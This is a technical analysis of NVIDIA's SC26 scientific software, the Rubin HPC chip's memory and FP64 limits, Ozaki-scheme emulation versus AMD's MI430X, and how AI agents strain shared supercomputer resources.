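**cuPhoton.xBeam** processes recordings from the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of 13 radio observatories that takes pictures of black holes. The ring around the black hole in the galaxy M87 spans 42 microarcseconds, too small for any single radio dish to resolve, so astronomers combine signals from dishes thousands of kilometres apart.

The same radio wave reaches each dish at a slightly different time. xBeam shifts the recordings to line them up, corrects for the Earth's rotation, and uses a Fourier transform to split each signal into frequencies. For stations a and b it then multiplies the two signals at each frequency f and averages over a short interval:

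V(f) = average of Xₐ(f) × X_b*(f)

The asterisk stands for the complex conjugate. The result, called a visibility, measures how strongly the sky's brightness varies at one scale and in one direction. Thirteen stations form 78 pairs, and each pair gives one visibility per frequency channel and time interval. Other programs then calibrate the visibilities and reconstruct an image. xBeam can write its output in the format of DiFX, an established program for the same job, so astronomers can keep using their existing tools for those steps. NVIDIA is developing xBeam with the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics and MIT's Haystack Observatory.

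**cuPhoton.xLens** is a library for simulating the plasma in fusion reactors, according to Deutscher. That description may be wrong, because NVIDIA presents cuPhoton as software for analysing data from telescopes, X-rays and laser experiments, and its xBeam tutorial calls the other parts imaging modules. It is worth checking the code repository before planning to use xLens.

**cuSpa** is for biologists who study how cells are arranged in tissue. Their software draws a polygon around each cell in a microscope image. A program then has to compare huge numbers of polygons to find which cells touch or which cell contains a particular molecule. Deutscher says that cuSpa speeds up these calculations and that NVIDIA is releasing it as open source.

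**rapids-singlecell**, which existed before SC26, analyses tables that record how active each gene is in each cell. Most genes are inactive in any one cell, so most of the entries are zero. NVIDIA says Rubin HPC will handle this kind of sparse data faster. The change at SC26 is that NVIDIA now supplies the tool in a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. This matters because people and agents can both fail to install scientific software, as Kamatar and colleagues did on Aurora.

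Deutscher is the only source here for cuSpa and the container, although NVIDIA's conference page lists single-cell biology among the fields the new libraries cover.

### The tools from June

Agents that search for materials probably have more use for ALCHEMI, a set of chemistry and materials tools that NVIDIA expanded at the Hamburg conference in June. *From Materials Simulation to Experimental Astronomy* describes two services that NVIDIA released in March. One relaxes many structures at once, and the other simulates the motion of many groups of atoms over time. A small molecule uses only a fraction of a GPU, so processing thousands together is much more efficient. A separate toolkit helps researchers train their own surrogates for the forces between atoms, and in August NVIDIA (2026) published a guide to using it through coding agents.

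NVIDIA also announced an ALCHEMI service for the DFT program VASP. It runs several VASP calculations at once on a single GPU and relaxes three times as many structures per hour. This helps with independent candidates but not with sequential runs.

DAQIRI moves data from fast detectors straight into NVIDIA's software. CERN's ATLAS experiment produces far more collision data than it can store, so it rejects over 99% of it. The A-GHOST project uses DAQIRI to run an AI model in real time on data that ATLAS would normally discard, looking for interesting signals. A language model is much too slow to inspect individual collisions, so AI that works directly on this stream has to be a small, specialised network. An agent could still use the results to decide what to measure next. NVIDIA's *Enabling Real-Time AI for Scientific Instruments with GPU-Native Data Acquisition* (2026) similarly argues for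 using live measurements to adjust processes and guide experiments.

The first version of cuPhoton, which NVIDIA developed with researchers at Princeton, was for images from the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile. The observatory and the chip are named after the same astronomer. NVIDIA called it "reference code", meaning an example for scientists to adapt, and promised it for the summer. A tutorial on using it for image analysis appeared on NVIDIA's developer forum on 7 October.

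### Checking the speedups

NVIDIA's figures for this software range from 3 to 14,900, and they measure very different things.

| Task | Speedup | Hardware | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| xBeam: "a month" of telescope analysis, as Deutscher reports | about 5,400 times | not given | past practice |
| xBeam: correlating 10 terabytes | about 460 times | 64 GPUs in a Vera Rubin NVL72 | an x86 CPU baseline |
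| cuPhoton: loading and reading images | 14,900 times | GB200 NVL72 systems | not given |
| cuPhoton: processing and analysing signals | up to 8,400 times | 32 Grace Blackwell superchips | not given |
| ALCHEMI: screening materials at Lila Sciences | 50 times | not given | not given |
| ALCHEMI: relaxing structures with VASP | 3 times | GPUs running several calculations each | not given |

The first figure comes from Deutscher's report that, according to NVIDIA, xBeam can do in eight minutes what historically took a month, which is a speedup of 5,400 for a 30-day month. The speedup was much smaller in the test in NVIDIA's tutorial, where 64 GPUs finished in 70 seconds and the CPU baseline took 31,992 seconds, or 8.89 hours. At those rates, the baseline would need about two and a half days to do what the GPUs do in eight minutes, and a month is about 12 times as long. For the larger figure,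 NVIDIA might have used more GPUs or a slower baseline, or the month might include work other than correlation.

Even the factor of 460 compares a whole rack of GPUs with a CPU system of unstated size. That is about seven times the baseline per GPU. If the baseline was a single processor, an observatory with a CPU cluster would see a far smaller gain, because a cluster can also split xBeam's work into separate stretches of observing time. Cost or energy per terabyte would be a more useful comparison for anyone choosing between GPUs and CPUs.

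The rack is still fast in absolute terms, processing about 143 gigabytes a second. Thirteen telescopes each recording at their top rate of 64 gigabits a second would produce 104 gigabytes a second, so one rack could correlate the data faster than the entire network records it.

But correlation is only the first stage, and the scientific arguments have been about the later ones. The telescopes recorded the data for the first black hole image in April 2017, two years before the image came out. The measurements were so sparse that the shape of the ring depended on how astronomers processed them, and some reanalyses found no clear ring. Lai, Thyagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Independent interferometric observable confirms black hole shadow in M87*, used quantities that calibration errors don't affect and recovered the ring from three separate years of observations. Their contribution was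 a better method of reconstruction, which a faster correlator would not have provided.

The June figures for cuPhoton are even harder to interpret without a baseline. In an earlier project to analyse X-ray data on 32 of the same superchips, NVIDIA replaced a program that fitted curves one after another with one that fitted them in batches across all the GPUs. If the cuPhoton comparison was similar, much of the 8,400-fold gain came from replacing a sequential program with a parallel one on a large machine. That benefits a scientist who still uses the old program, but it shows little about how NVIDIA's chips compare with a well-written program on a large CPU cluster. In the X-ray project, reading files became 165 times as fast, about a ninetieth of the gain that NVIDIA reports for loading telescope images. Such numbers depend heavily on what is being compared, and the two projects had different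 file formats and starting points.

Loading is also only part of an analysis, so Amdahl's law limits the overall gain.

The same law limits the gain at Lila Sciences, an American company building an autonomous laboratory. Lila used ALCHEMI to search for magnetic materials. Screening became 50 times as fast, while the magnetic calculations on the shortlisted candidates sped up by only 30%. If each stage originally took 50 hours, screening would drop to one hour and the magnetic calculations to about 38, so the campaign would finish roughly 2.5 times as fast. Gains in separate stages don't multiply, despite NVIDIA's statement that "the speedups compound", and the slow stage soon takes up most of the total time.

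No agent directed any of these tests. An agent gains more than a scientist from the same routine only if it calls it many more times, or if it can use a library that the scientist wouldn't have had time to learn.

### Nemotron for Science

An agent also needs a language model, and NVIDIA now offers one for scientific work. Nemotron for Science, announced on the same day as Rubin HPC, combines an existing model with a chemistry dataset and instructions for further training. All of it is free, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science* (2026) interprets the offer as a way to sell NVIDIA's hardware.

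The model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, came out in October 2026. It has 124 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only about a tenth of them for each token, so it does roughly as much arithmetic per token as a model with 12 billion parameters. All 124 billion must still be held in memory. At 4 bits each they take up about 62 gigabytes, which fits in the 128 gigabytes of a DGX Spark, NVIDIA's desktop machine. "VL" stands for vision and language, so the model can read a chart or a microscope image as well as text.

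Part of the model uses Mamba-2, a design that condenses the earlier text into a summary of fixed size. The usual design, the transformer, looks back over all the earlier text for each new token, which takes more work as the text grows. Mamba-2 should therefore help agents, which accumulate long histories of logs and tool results, though its summary can lose details.

Because the model is open, a laboratory can download it and train it further, which is called post-training. The dataset, LitmusBench v0.2, contains nearly 50,000 chemistry questions based on molecular properties and experimental results from drug discovery. NVIDIA says the dataset should help models predict properties such as how well a molecule dissolves and how the body processes it.

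Such questions suit a method that needs no human to grade the answers. Here is an invented example:

*Which of these molecules dissolves better in water: phenol or naphthalene?*

The model writes eight attempts, each with its own reasoning and a final answer. A program compares each answer with the measured result (phenol) and awards 1 point if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. If five attempts are right, the average score is 0.625. One common version of the method subtracts this average from each score, so a correct attempt counts as +0.375 and a wrong one as −0.625. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. Over thousands of questions, the model comes to favour reasoning that leads to correct answers. If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing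 from the question.

The weakness is that the program checks only the final answer. On a question with two options, a model that guesses is right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever bad reasoning came before the guess. Questions that ask for a number within a narrow range reduce this problem.

NVIDIA offers LitmusBench for both training and evaluation, so users have to keep the questions they train on separate from the ones they test on. A model that has trained on a test question, or on one about a nearly identical molecule, can score well without having learned chemistry that applies to new molecules. A high score also wouldn't show that the model can run a simulation, because predicting solubility from a molecule's structure is a different skill from choosing a DFT setting or noticing that a calculation has gone wrong. An agent with good tools could often look up or calculate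 the solubility instead of predicting it.

### Lila's quantum dots and the national laboratories

Lila Sciences post-trained Nemotron to design recipes for quantum dots, semiconductor crystals a few nanometres wide whose colour depends on their size. A recipe specifies the ingredients, temperatures and reaction times. According to 24/7 Wall St., Lila's model reached 61% accuracy, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and cost far less to run.

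The summary omits GPT-6 Astra's score, the two costs and the scoring method. The scoring method matters most, because "accuracy" could mean that the model's recipe matched a published one, that it picked the right option from a list, or that a laboratory made the dots and they had the intended colour. The first two would test knowledge of existing chemistry, and only the third would show that the new recipes work. The number of test questions also matters, because with 100 questions the margin of error on 61% is about 10 percentage points either way, so a narrow lead could be chance.

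The result makes it plausible that a small model with specialised training can beat a much larger general one at a narrow task. It doesn't show that Nemotron is the better model for science overall, or that GPT-6 Astra would still lose if it could consult Lila's training data. The lower running cost presumably excludes what Lila spent on post-training, which the company recovers only if it uses the model heavily. The task was to write recipes, so the score doesn't measure how well the model operates simulations.

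Argonne National Laboratory in the United States and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany are building Nemotron 3.5 Super VL into their agents for drug discovery and other research. NVIDIA describes this as integration work, so it shows that two major centres are interested in the model, not that it has led to discoveries. An open model is practical for both centres because they can run it on their own machines and keep unpublished data in-house. They can also use the same version for years, whereas a company that sells access to a model can change or withdraw it mid-study.

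## What the Rubin HPC chip would change in a simulation

Libraries and language models help agents on the GPUs that laboratories already own. Rubin HPC is supposed to make the simulations themselves faster, but its core count is a poor guide to whether it will. In many simulations, the cores already spend most of their time waiting for data. Others are limited by FP64 arithmetic, and the number of CUDA cores doesn't determine FP64 speed because NVIDIA decides separately how much FP64 hardware to include.

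### The core count and the node

NVIDIA groups its CUDA cores into streaming multiprocessors. The current Rubin GPU has 224 of these with 128 cores each, or 28,672 cores in total. A chip with more than 50,000 cores would need at least 74% more cores, for a total of at least 391 multiprocessors of the same size.

More than 50,000 cores may not fit on one piece of silicon (a die), because the machines that print circuits can cover only a limited area at a time. NVIDIA describes the current Rubin as two dies, each already as large as those machines allow, joined by a fast link into one GPU. Three such dies would hold 43,008 cores, which is too few. Four would hold 57,344, enough to pass 50,000 even with an eighth of the multiprocessors switched off. Chipmakers often switch some off to work around manufacturing faults.

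Kampman's inference that Rubin HPC has four dies fits the arithmetic, but by 2028 NVIDIA could be using a manufacturing process that packs more cores onto each die. TechSpot also points out that NVIDIA originally planned a four-die chip called Rubin Ultra and has reportedly scaled it back.

More is known about the node. According to ServerNews, its two Vera CPUs and four GPUs sit on two identical "superchips". NVIDIA already offers the same arrangement with current Rubin GPUs as the Vera Rubin NVL4, which it expected manufacturers to start selling in the last quarter of 2026. A centre that adapts its programs to the NVL4 now would probably find the later node familiar.

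Few simulation programs run entirely on the GPU, so the connection to the CPU matters too. On the current Rubin, it carries 1,800 gigabytes a second, seven times the 256 gigabytes of the standard PCIe connection. A program can therefore leave some steps on the CPU without losing as much time to copying data. NVIDIA hasn't given the speed of this connection for Rubin HPC.

### When memory sets the speed

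HPC programmers use the roofline model to estimate how fast a calculation can run on a given chip:

attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Operations per byte" is the amount of arithmetic a program does for each byte it fetches from memory. The arithmetic units limit the program's speed when this ratio is high, and memory limits it when the ratio is low, in which case extra cores don't make the program faster.

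NVIDIA gives the current Rubin's peak memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes a second, 2.8 times that of Blackwell. The chip's native FP64 peak is 33 teraflops, or 33 trillion floating-point operations a second. A program therefore needs at least 1.5 operations per byte of memory traffic (33 divided by 22) to keep the FP64 units busy.

Many simulations fall far short of that. In the implicit heat calculation, for example, an iterative solver such as cuISS spends much of its time multiplying the sparse (mostly zero) matrix of coefficients by a vector, its current guess at the temperatures. For each nonzero coefficient, the program reads the coefficient itself (8 bytes in FP64) and a column number that identifies the matching temperature (4 bytes). It multiplies the two values and adds the result to a running total. That makes 2 operations for 12 bytes, so the limit is

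22 × 2/12 ≈ 3.7 teraflops

or about a ninth of the chip's native FP64 peak.

A simulation of a block of metal with 1,000 cells along each side has a billion equations with seven coefficients each. The coefficients and their column numbers fill 84 gigabytes, and reading them once takes 3.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic would take only 0.4 milliseconds if the data were already in place, so the FP64 units are idle about nine tenths of the time. With 74% more cores and the same memory, the multiplication would still take 3.8 milliseconds.

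The estimate is also generous, because it assumes that the memory delivers its peak bandwidth and that fetching the temperatures takes no time. On HPCG, a benchmark built around sparse matrices, the leading supercomputers typically reach only a few per cent of their peak floating-point performance.

The simpler method, which updates each cell directly from its neighbours, does somewhat better. In three dimensions it takes about eight operations per cell. If each temperature stays in the chip's cache (a small, fast memory) until all the neighbouring cells have been updated, the program reads 8 bytes and writes 8 bytes per cell. It therefore does half an operation per byte, which limits it to 11 teraflops.

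Multiplying two full matrices is different because the program uses every number many times. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, it does 2 trillion operations on 2.4 gigabytes of data, or more than 800 operations per byte. The arithmetic units limit the speed of this calculation, so faster units would shorten it.

NVIDIA acknowledges the problem by promising a "balanced design," but it hasn't promised that memory bandwidth will grow by the same 74% as the core count. With that increase, bandwidth would reach about 38 terabytes a second and the sparse product could run at 6.4 teraflops.

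NVIDIA's claim of "3x the performance of Blackwell" is hard to reconcile with memory bandwidth growing in proportion to the core count. If bandwidth did grow that much, programs limited by memory would run nearly five times as fast as on Blackwell, and NVIDIA would have little reason to advertise three. The current Rubin should already run these programs about 2.8 times as fast as Blackwell. If the threefold figure refers to them, Rubin HPC would be only 7% faster than a chip NVIDIA sells today. That would be a small improvement for a large class of simulations, so the figure probably refers to something else.

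### What sparse data acceleration is for

NVIDIA says that work in climate modelling, engineering, genomics and finance often follows the same pattern. As TechSpot explains it, a program takes a few scattered values from a huge dataset, does a short calculation and repeats this an enormous number of times. The new hardware is supposed to speed up four kinds of routine:

- **Sparse matrix operations**, as in the heat solver. The column numbers send the program to values that may lie anywhere in memory.
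- **Stencil computations**, which update each cell from its neighbours. A neighbour in space can be a long way off in memory. In the grid with 1,000 cells per side, the cell directly above is a million entries away, or 8 megabytes.
- **Sorting**, which moves a lot of data and does hardly any arithmetic.
- **Reductions**, which boil a long list down to one number, such as the total energy of a system. Adding up FP64 numbers takes one operation per 8 bytes, so even at full bandwidth it can't exceed 2.75 teraflops on the current Rubin.

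Scattered data makes the memory problem worse because current NVIDIA GPUs read memory in pieces of at least 32 bytes. If every temperature in the sparse product needs its own fetch, the program moves 12 bytes for each coefficient and its column number, plus 32 bytes to get an 8-byte temperature. The limit then falls from 3.7 teraflops to 1.0.

A chip that could fetch only the 8 bytes it needs would move 20 bytes instead of 44 and run up to 2.2 times as fast. If it could also keep all the temperatures in cache, it would run up to 3.7 times as fast. Neither improvement requires more bandwidth or more cores. Both figures assume a worst case, though. Neighbouring cells in a heat simulation are mostly close together in memory, so one fetch often brings in several useful values and the speedup would be smaller. A network of genes or bank loans is more irregular and might benefit more.

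NVIDIA also uses "sparsity" for a different feature of its AI chips. Language models compare each token with earlier ones and give each comparison a score. The current Rubin can compress these scores into a "2:4" pattern, which keeps two values in every group of four and records their positions. The Tensor cores then skip the other two.

This works in a language model, which can lose some small values and still work well. A simulation usually can't. Its zeros come from the physics, because a cell exchanges heat only with its neighbours, and dropping a nonzero coefficient changes the equations. The nonzero values also don't fit the 2:4 pattern. Each row of the heat matrix has only seven among a billion entries, but three of them sit side by side, for the cell itself and its neighbours to the left and right. When all three land in the same group of four, the pattern has to discard one. The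 feature planned for Rubin HPC is supposed to deliver the values the program needs, rather than save arithmetic by skipping values as the AI feature does.

NVIDIA hasn't said how it will do this. It could be a larger cache, a unit that collects scattered values before the cores need them, or a change to the memory itself. NVIDIA also hasn't said whether existing programs will benefit without changes. If they have to call new library routines, agents that already use CUDA-X would benefit sooner than the many older simulation codes with their own solvers. Buyers can't infer from the name alone whether to expect a 10% improvement or a threefold one.

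### NVLink and its units

When several GPUs in a node or a rack share a simulation, they swap the values at the edges of their blocks over NVLink.

Press reports give the bandwidth of NVLink 6, the current version, as 3.6 terabytes, 3 terabytes or 3.6 terabits a second. NVIDIA's description of the Rubin GPU gives 3,600 gigabytes, or 3.6 terabytes, so the terabit figure is wrong. The company's launch announcement, as carried by Signal Integrity Journal, supports this with a total of 260 terabytes a second for a rack of 72 GPUs, or about 3.6 terabytes per GPU.

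The reported 3 terabytes per second may reflect a reduction by NVIDIA rather than an error. ServerNews refers to 3.6 terabytes per second as the speed originally planned for NVLink 6, though NVIDIA's own description still gives that higher number.

If ServerNews's unconfirmed figure of 3.6 terabytes per second for NVLink 7 is right, each Rubin HPC GPU would gain little or no bandwidth over NVLink 6 as first announced. TechSpot notes that earlier roadmaps paired NVLink 7 with much larger groups of connected GPUs, so the improvement may be that it connects more of them. That would matter for Rubin HPC only if NVIDIA uses NVLink to connect more than the four GPUs in a node. Data sent to GPUs outside the NVLink group has to travel over the supercomputer's slower network.

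Simulations vary greatly in how much they depend on NVLink. If each GPU in the direct heat calculation holds a block with 1,000 cells per side, it reads and writes 16 gigabytes in its own memory in every time step, which takes 0.73 milliseconds. NVLink 6 can move the 48 megabytes on the block's six faces in 0.013 milliseconds, under 2% of that time, so doubling the link's speed would save almost nothing.

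Smaller blocks have more surface relative to their volume. With 100 cells per side, the exchange would take about 18% as long as the memory traffic, and the fixed delay in starting each transfer would matter more. Rubin has a feature that cuts this delay by making it easier for the receiving GPU to detect when a transfer has finished.

Programs that rely on three-dimensional Fourier transforms, including many turbulence simulations and many DFT programs, have the most to gain. Each GPU has to send most of its data to the others during the transform, because every result depends on every input. Moving 16 gigabytes takes about 4.4 milliseconds over NVLink 6, compared with 0.7 milliseconds from the GPU's own memory. A faster link could help these programs more than either extra cores or better handling of sparse data.

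### Native double precision

At the Hamburg conference in June, NVIDIA (2026) advertised 5 petaflops (5,000 teraflops) of native FP64 in a single rack with up to 144 Rubin GPUs, or about 35 teraflops per GPU. The usual figure of 33 teraflops per GPU would give 4.75 petaflops, so the company seems to have rounded up.

"Native" means that the chip has circuits that multiply and add 64-bit numbers directly. NVIDIA's native FP64 speed has not improved for years. TechBriefly (2026) notes that Rubin's 33 teraflops is one less than the H100's, a four-year-old GPU. Over the same period, NVIDIA made low-precision arithmetic much faster, and Rubin can now do about 1,500 operations in a 4-bit format in the time it takes to do one in FP64.

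FP64 circuits take up space on the die, and AI models don't need them, so this was a sensible choice for a company that sells most of its chips for AI. But it left scientists with a GPU whose fastest circuits were low-precision and of little use for their most demanding calculations. NVIDIA's answer is software that performs FP64 matrix multiplication on those circuits.

### How emulation works

NVIDIA's software uses a method called the Ozaki scheme, which works much like long multiplication. Suppose a machine can only multiply two-digit numbers and has to work out 1234 × 5678. It cuts each number into two slices, 12 and 34, and 56 and 78, and multiplies every slice of one by every slice of the other:

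12 × 56 = 672, which counts 10,000 times

12 × 78 + 34 × 56 = 2,840, which counts 100 times

34 × 78 = 2,652

Adding 6,720,000, 284,000 and 2,652 gives 7,006,652, the exact answer.

The same trick works for whole matrices. If A = 100A₁ + A₀ and B = 100B₁ + B₀, then

AB = 10,000A₁B₁ + 100(A₁B₀ + A₀B₁) + A₀B₀

and each product on the right involves only small whole numbers, which Tensor cores multiply very quickly. Because these are integers, the Tensor cores make no rounding errors as they add up the results.

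An FP64 number has 53 significant bits, so it takes eight slices of seven bits each, and multiplying every pair of slices takes 64 small matrix products. A program can usually leave out 28 of them because they affect only digits beyond the last one it keeps. That leaves 36, so emulation is worthwhile only because low-precision arithmetic is so much faster.

In October 2025, NVIDIA added emulation of this kind to cuBLAS. In November 2026, three days before the Rubin HPC announcement, it released Ozaki-II, a newer version that needs fewer matrix multiplications. Ozaki-II uses the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about whole numbers.

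Multiplying 17 by 23 this way starts with the remainders of both numbers after division by 7, 8 and 9. For 17 they are 3, 1 and 8, and for 23 they are 2, 7 and 5. Multiplying each pair and taking remainders again gives 6, 7 and 4. The only number from 0 to 503 with those remainders is 391, the right answer. The range ends at 503 because 7 × 8 × 9 = 504, so a larger result needs more divisors.

Ozaki-II takes one small matrix multiplication per divisor, instead of combining every slice with every other. The product of two 53-bit numbers can have 106 bits, and summing thousands of products adds about a dozen more. With divisors of about eight bits each, roughly 15 small matrix products are enough, compared with 36 before. That fits NVIDIA's measurement that Ozaki-II runs twice as fast as the earlier method on a GB200 Blackwell system.

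Emulation has more trouble with numbers of very different sizes. Both methods apply a common scale to the numbers in a matrix row before converting them to integers. If one entry is 1234 and another is 0.5678, two slices that cover the thousands down to the units will capture the first exactly but turn the second into zero. The program then has to use more slices, which takes longer, or switch to native FP64. A cuBLAS component called Automatic Dynamic Precision makes this decision based on the data, and NVIDIA says the results keep full double-precision accuracy.

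### What NVIDIA measured

On current Rubin GPUs in an NVL72 rack, FP64 matrix multiplication with Ozaki-II reached up to 175 teraflops, 5.5 times the native speed. On the GB200 it reached 147 teraflops, 3.9 times native. Native speed is therefore about 32 teraflops on Rubin and 38 on the GB200, so Rubin's multiple is larger partly because its native speed is lower.

How much a whole program speeds up depends on how much of its time goes to matrix multiplication. NVIDIA tested coupled cluster calculations, an accurate and very demanding method in quantum chemistry. Emulation made the full calculation run twice as fast on Rubin and 1.4 times as fast on the GB200. By Amdahl's law, matrix multiplication must have taken about 61% of the original running time on Rubin and 38% on the GB200. The larger share on Rubin makes sense, since its memory is faster and its native FP64 is slower.

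When the same program used lower precision for part of the work, the gains rose to 5 times on Rubin and 3.5 times on the GB200. These gains depend partly on the chip and partly on a chemist's decision about where lower precision is safe.

NVIDIA also tested BerkeleyGW, a program that calculates how electrons in a material respond to being excited, for example by light. The program multiplies matrices of complex numbers. Each complex multiplication normally takes four real ones, but a new method in cuBLAS needs only two. NVIDIA reports a speedup of 6.6 times over native complex multiplication on Rubin. That figure isn't directly comparable to the doubling in the chemistry program, which NVIDIA measured from start to finish.

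These are good results for programs that multiply large matrices, and scientists don't have to rewrite their code to get them. But NVIDIA took the measurements itself, on two applications it chose.

NVIDIA's *cuBLAS Patches* records that early versions of emulated FP64 could give wrong results or corrupt data on Blackwell GPUs when certain outside software ran at the same time, and that they could also freeze. NVIDIA has fixed both faults. The same notes list errors in ordinary matrix routines, so such bugs aren't unique to emulation. But a wrong number from a trusted library is hard for a person or an agent to spot. Repeating a few runs in native FP64 would check for such errors with little extra computing.

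### Why emulation doesn't help sparse or stencil code

Emulation replaces one slow multiplication with many fast ones. This is worthwhile in a dense matrix product, where the GPU loads a number once and uses it thousands of times. The sparse heat calculation uses each coefficient only once. The GPU can already do FP64 arithmetic nine times faster than memory can supply the data for this calculation, so even infinitely fast multiplication would leave the running time almost unchanged.

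Slicing could make matters worse by adding data. Ozaki-II stores about 15 one-byte remainders alongside each original 8-byte number, for a total of about 23 bytes. This may be why AMD says, as Kampman reports, that emulation triples memory use. A library can limit the extra storage by converting one part of a matrix at a time. In a sparse calculation, though, the program would have to produce all the remainders for a number that it uses only once.

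AMD also says that Ozaki schemes suit less than 10% of HPC workloads, while NVIDIA says that "many scientific simulations" spend most of their time on dense matrix multiplication. Both could be true, because a centre may run hundreds of programs of which only a few multiply large matrices, and those few may still use much of its computing time if they are popular chemistry codes. Each company has chosen the description that favours its own chip. A centre can find out which description fits its own workload by measuring how much time its users' programs spend on dense matrix multiplication.

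### The comparison with AMD

AMD, by contrast, split its next generation of accelerators into the MI455X for AI and the MI430X for programs that need FP64, according to ADMIN Magazine's *SC25 Highlights*. AMD (2026) projects more than 200 teraflops of native FP64 for the MI430X, over six times Rubin's figure. The chip has 432 gigabytes of memory, according to Peddie (2026) in *AMD MI430X targets scientific computing and AI*, compared with Rubin's 288.

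Amir (2026) reported in July, in *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built*, that customers can't buy the MI430X until 2027. That is still a year ahead of Rubin HPC.

Critics say NVIDIA let native FP64 stagnate while it pursued the AI market, and that emulation covers only part of the gap. ServerNews largely agrees. AMD, which competes with NVIDIA, encourages this view. In *Researchers ‘recognize that AI will never replace HPC,’ says AMD executive*, Roach (2026) reports AMD's view that high-precision work will be around for a very long time.

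NVIDIA defends the chip partly on emulation and partly on memory. Dataconomy reports that Rubin's memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second is expected to make it faster in practice on programs that can't use emulation, even though its FP64 units are slower. The roofline model supports this for any program limited by memory bandwidth. NVIDIA also claims that the NVL4 delivers up to four times the performance of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, on scientific simulations. If that compares single GPUs, native FP64 can't explain the gain, because its throughput hasn't risen, but faster memory could, as could emulation in some programs.

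Some programs need a lot of arithmetic without multiplying any large matrices. In a simulation of a million stars that all attract one another, there are a trillion pairs (counting each in both directions), and each takes about 20 operations, while the positions and masses fill only 32 megabytes. Calculating all the forces once takes 0.6 seconds at 33 teraflops and 0.1 seconds at 200 teraflops. Neither emulation nor faster memory helps here. Programs that calculate chemical reactions separately in every cell of a flame can behave similarly.

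The table gives the roofline limits in teraflops for five calculations. The last column shows a hypothetical chip with AMD's projected 200 teraflops and the same memory bandwidth as Rubin, to isolate the effect of native FP64.

| Calculation in FP64 | Operations per byte | Rubin, native | Rubin with emulation | 200 teraflops native, Rubin's bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up a long list | 0.125 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
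| Sparse matrix times vector | 0.17 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| One step of the heat calculation | 0.5 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Gravity between a million stars | hundreds of thousands | 33 | 33 | 200 |
| Large dense matrix product | hundreds | 33 | 175 (measured) | 200 |

AMD's chip has a clear advantage in the gravity row, provided its 200 teraflops applies to ordinary arithmetic and not just to matrix operations. Emulation has closed most of the gap in dense matrix products. In the top three rows, AMD's extra FP64 units would sit idle, as would NVIDIA's extra CUDA cores.

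AMD's figure of less than 10% is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if emulation is useless for nine workloads in ten, those nine may not all need more native FP64. Many need better memory, and some programs of the gravity type do most of their work in FP32 and keep FP64 for the sums where errors build up. A buyer needs to know how many programs depend on fast native FP64, and neither company's claim includes that number.

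Emulation also raises a question of reliability. The international standard for floating-point arithmetic, IEEE 754, specifies exactly how a chip must round the result of each operation. An emulated matrix product can be as accurate as a native one and still differ in the last digits. Nicholas Malaya of AMD told reporters that compliance with the standard would validate emulation, and he proposed that the HPC community assemble a set of applications to test it. AMD is itself exploring emulation on an existing chip, the MI355X, so it disagrees with NVIDIA more about how much emulation can replace than about whether it is useful.

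In *SC'26 recap*, Lockwood (2026), who works at the storage company VAST Data and writes about supercomputer design, titles his notes on AMD "AMD was right". AMD decided to build separate chips for AI and HPC, and NVIDIA's announcement of a separate HPC chip offers some support for that decision. The announcement isn't a concession on FP64, though. The current Rubin includes a number format, TI16, that makes the Ozaki schemes faster, so NVIDIA has been designing hardware around emulation and may well continue.

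The core count gives a rough idea of Rubin HPC's native FP64 speed. The current Rubin reaches 33 teraflops of native FP64 with 28,672 CUDA cores. At the same ratio, 50,000 cores would give about 58 teraflops. The H100 had more FP64 hardware per core and reached 34 teraflops with 16,896 cores. At that ratio, 50,000 cores would give about 100 teraflops. To match the 200 teraflops AMD projects for the MI430X, NVIDIA would have to double the H100's ratio. If "3x the performance of Blackwell" refers to native FP64, the speeds implied by NVIDIA's cuBLAS tests put Rubin HPC at about 113 teraflops, more than three times the current Rubin's speed and a little over half of AMD's projection.

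## What happens when agents use shared supercomputers

Most scientists will use the Rubin HPC chip through a supercomputing centre, where their agents will share the machine with hundreds or thousands of other people. On one university cluster, users who run agents already submit more than half of the jobs, and much of the extra load falls on parts of the machine without GPUs.

### How a centre shares its machine

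A user first connects to a login node, one of a few front-end computers for editing files, compiling programs and submitting jobs. Many people share each login node. The calculations run on compute nodes, which the batch scheduler assigns to jobs.

All the nodes read and write the same parallel file system. It spreads large files over many storage servers, so thousands of processes can read a huge dataset at once. A smaller number of metadata servers track each file's name, size, permissions and location, and every directory listing goes through them.

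Centres also ration computing time. A research group usually gets a yearly allocation of core-hours or GPU-hours, and each job draws on it. Many schedulers apply a fairshare rule, which lowers the priority of a group that has recently used a lot of time. An agent that submits wasteful jobs can therefore use up its group's allocation and push colleagues' jobs back in the queue.

Lockwood traces many of the problems to the differences between supercomputers and laptops. A laptop has one user, its own disk, no queue and no hourly charge. The language models inside Claude Code and Codex were trained on records of developers working on laptops, and then in virtual machines with no other users. Their training never covered the habits that supercomputer users pick up from courses, colleagues and emailed complaints.

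Agents searching project folders on a shared supercomputer can slow down other users' work, whereas the same search on a laptop would inconvenience only its owner. Suppose a folder and its subfolders hold a million files, and a search sends two requests per file to a metadata server, with each request taking half a millisecond. The search takes about 17 minutes and sends 2,000 requests a second. Ten agents doing the same thing send 20,000 a second, and everyone else's directory listings slow down.

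### What the Harvard study measured

*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents behave on Harvard's main research cluster, which has more than 1,740 nodes, 122,000 CPU cores and 2,000 GPUs. Between 7 July and 1 August 2026, 1,611 users submitted about 7.1 million jobs there. The researchers combined the scheduler's records with data from a monitor that checked five times a second which programs were running on the login nodes.

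Agents and people use the same accounts, so the researchers had to infer whether an agent or a person had started each program. Every program on these computers has a parent, the program that started it. The researchers labelled a program as an agent's if its chain of parents led back to a known harness such as Claude Code, and as a person's if the chain led to an ordinary terminal session with no harness in between. They left out programs that fitted neither description.

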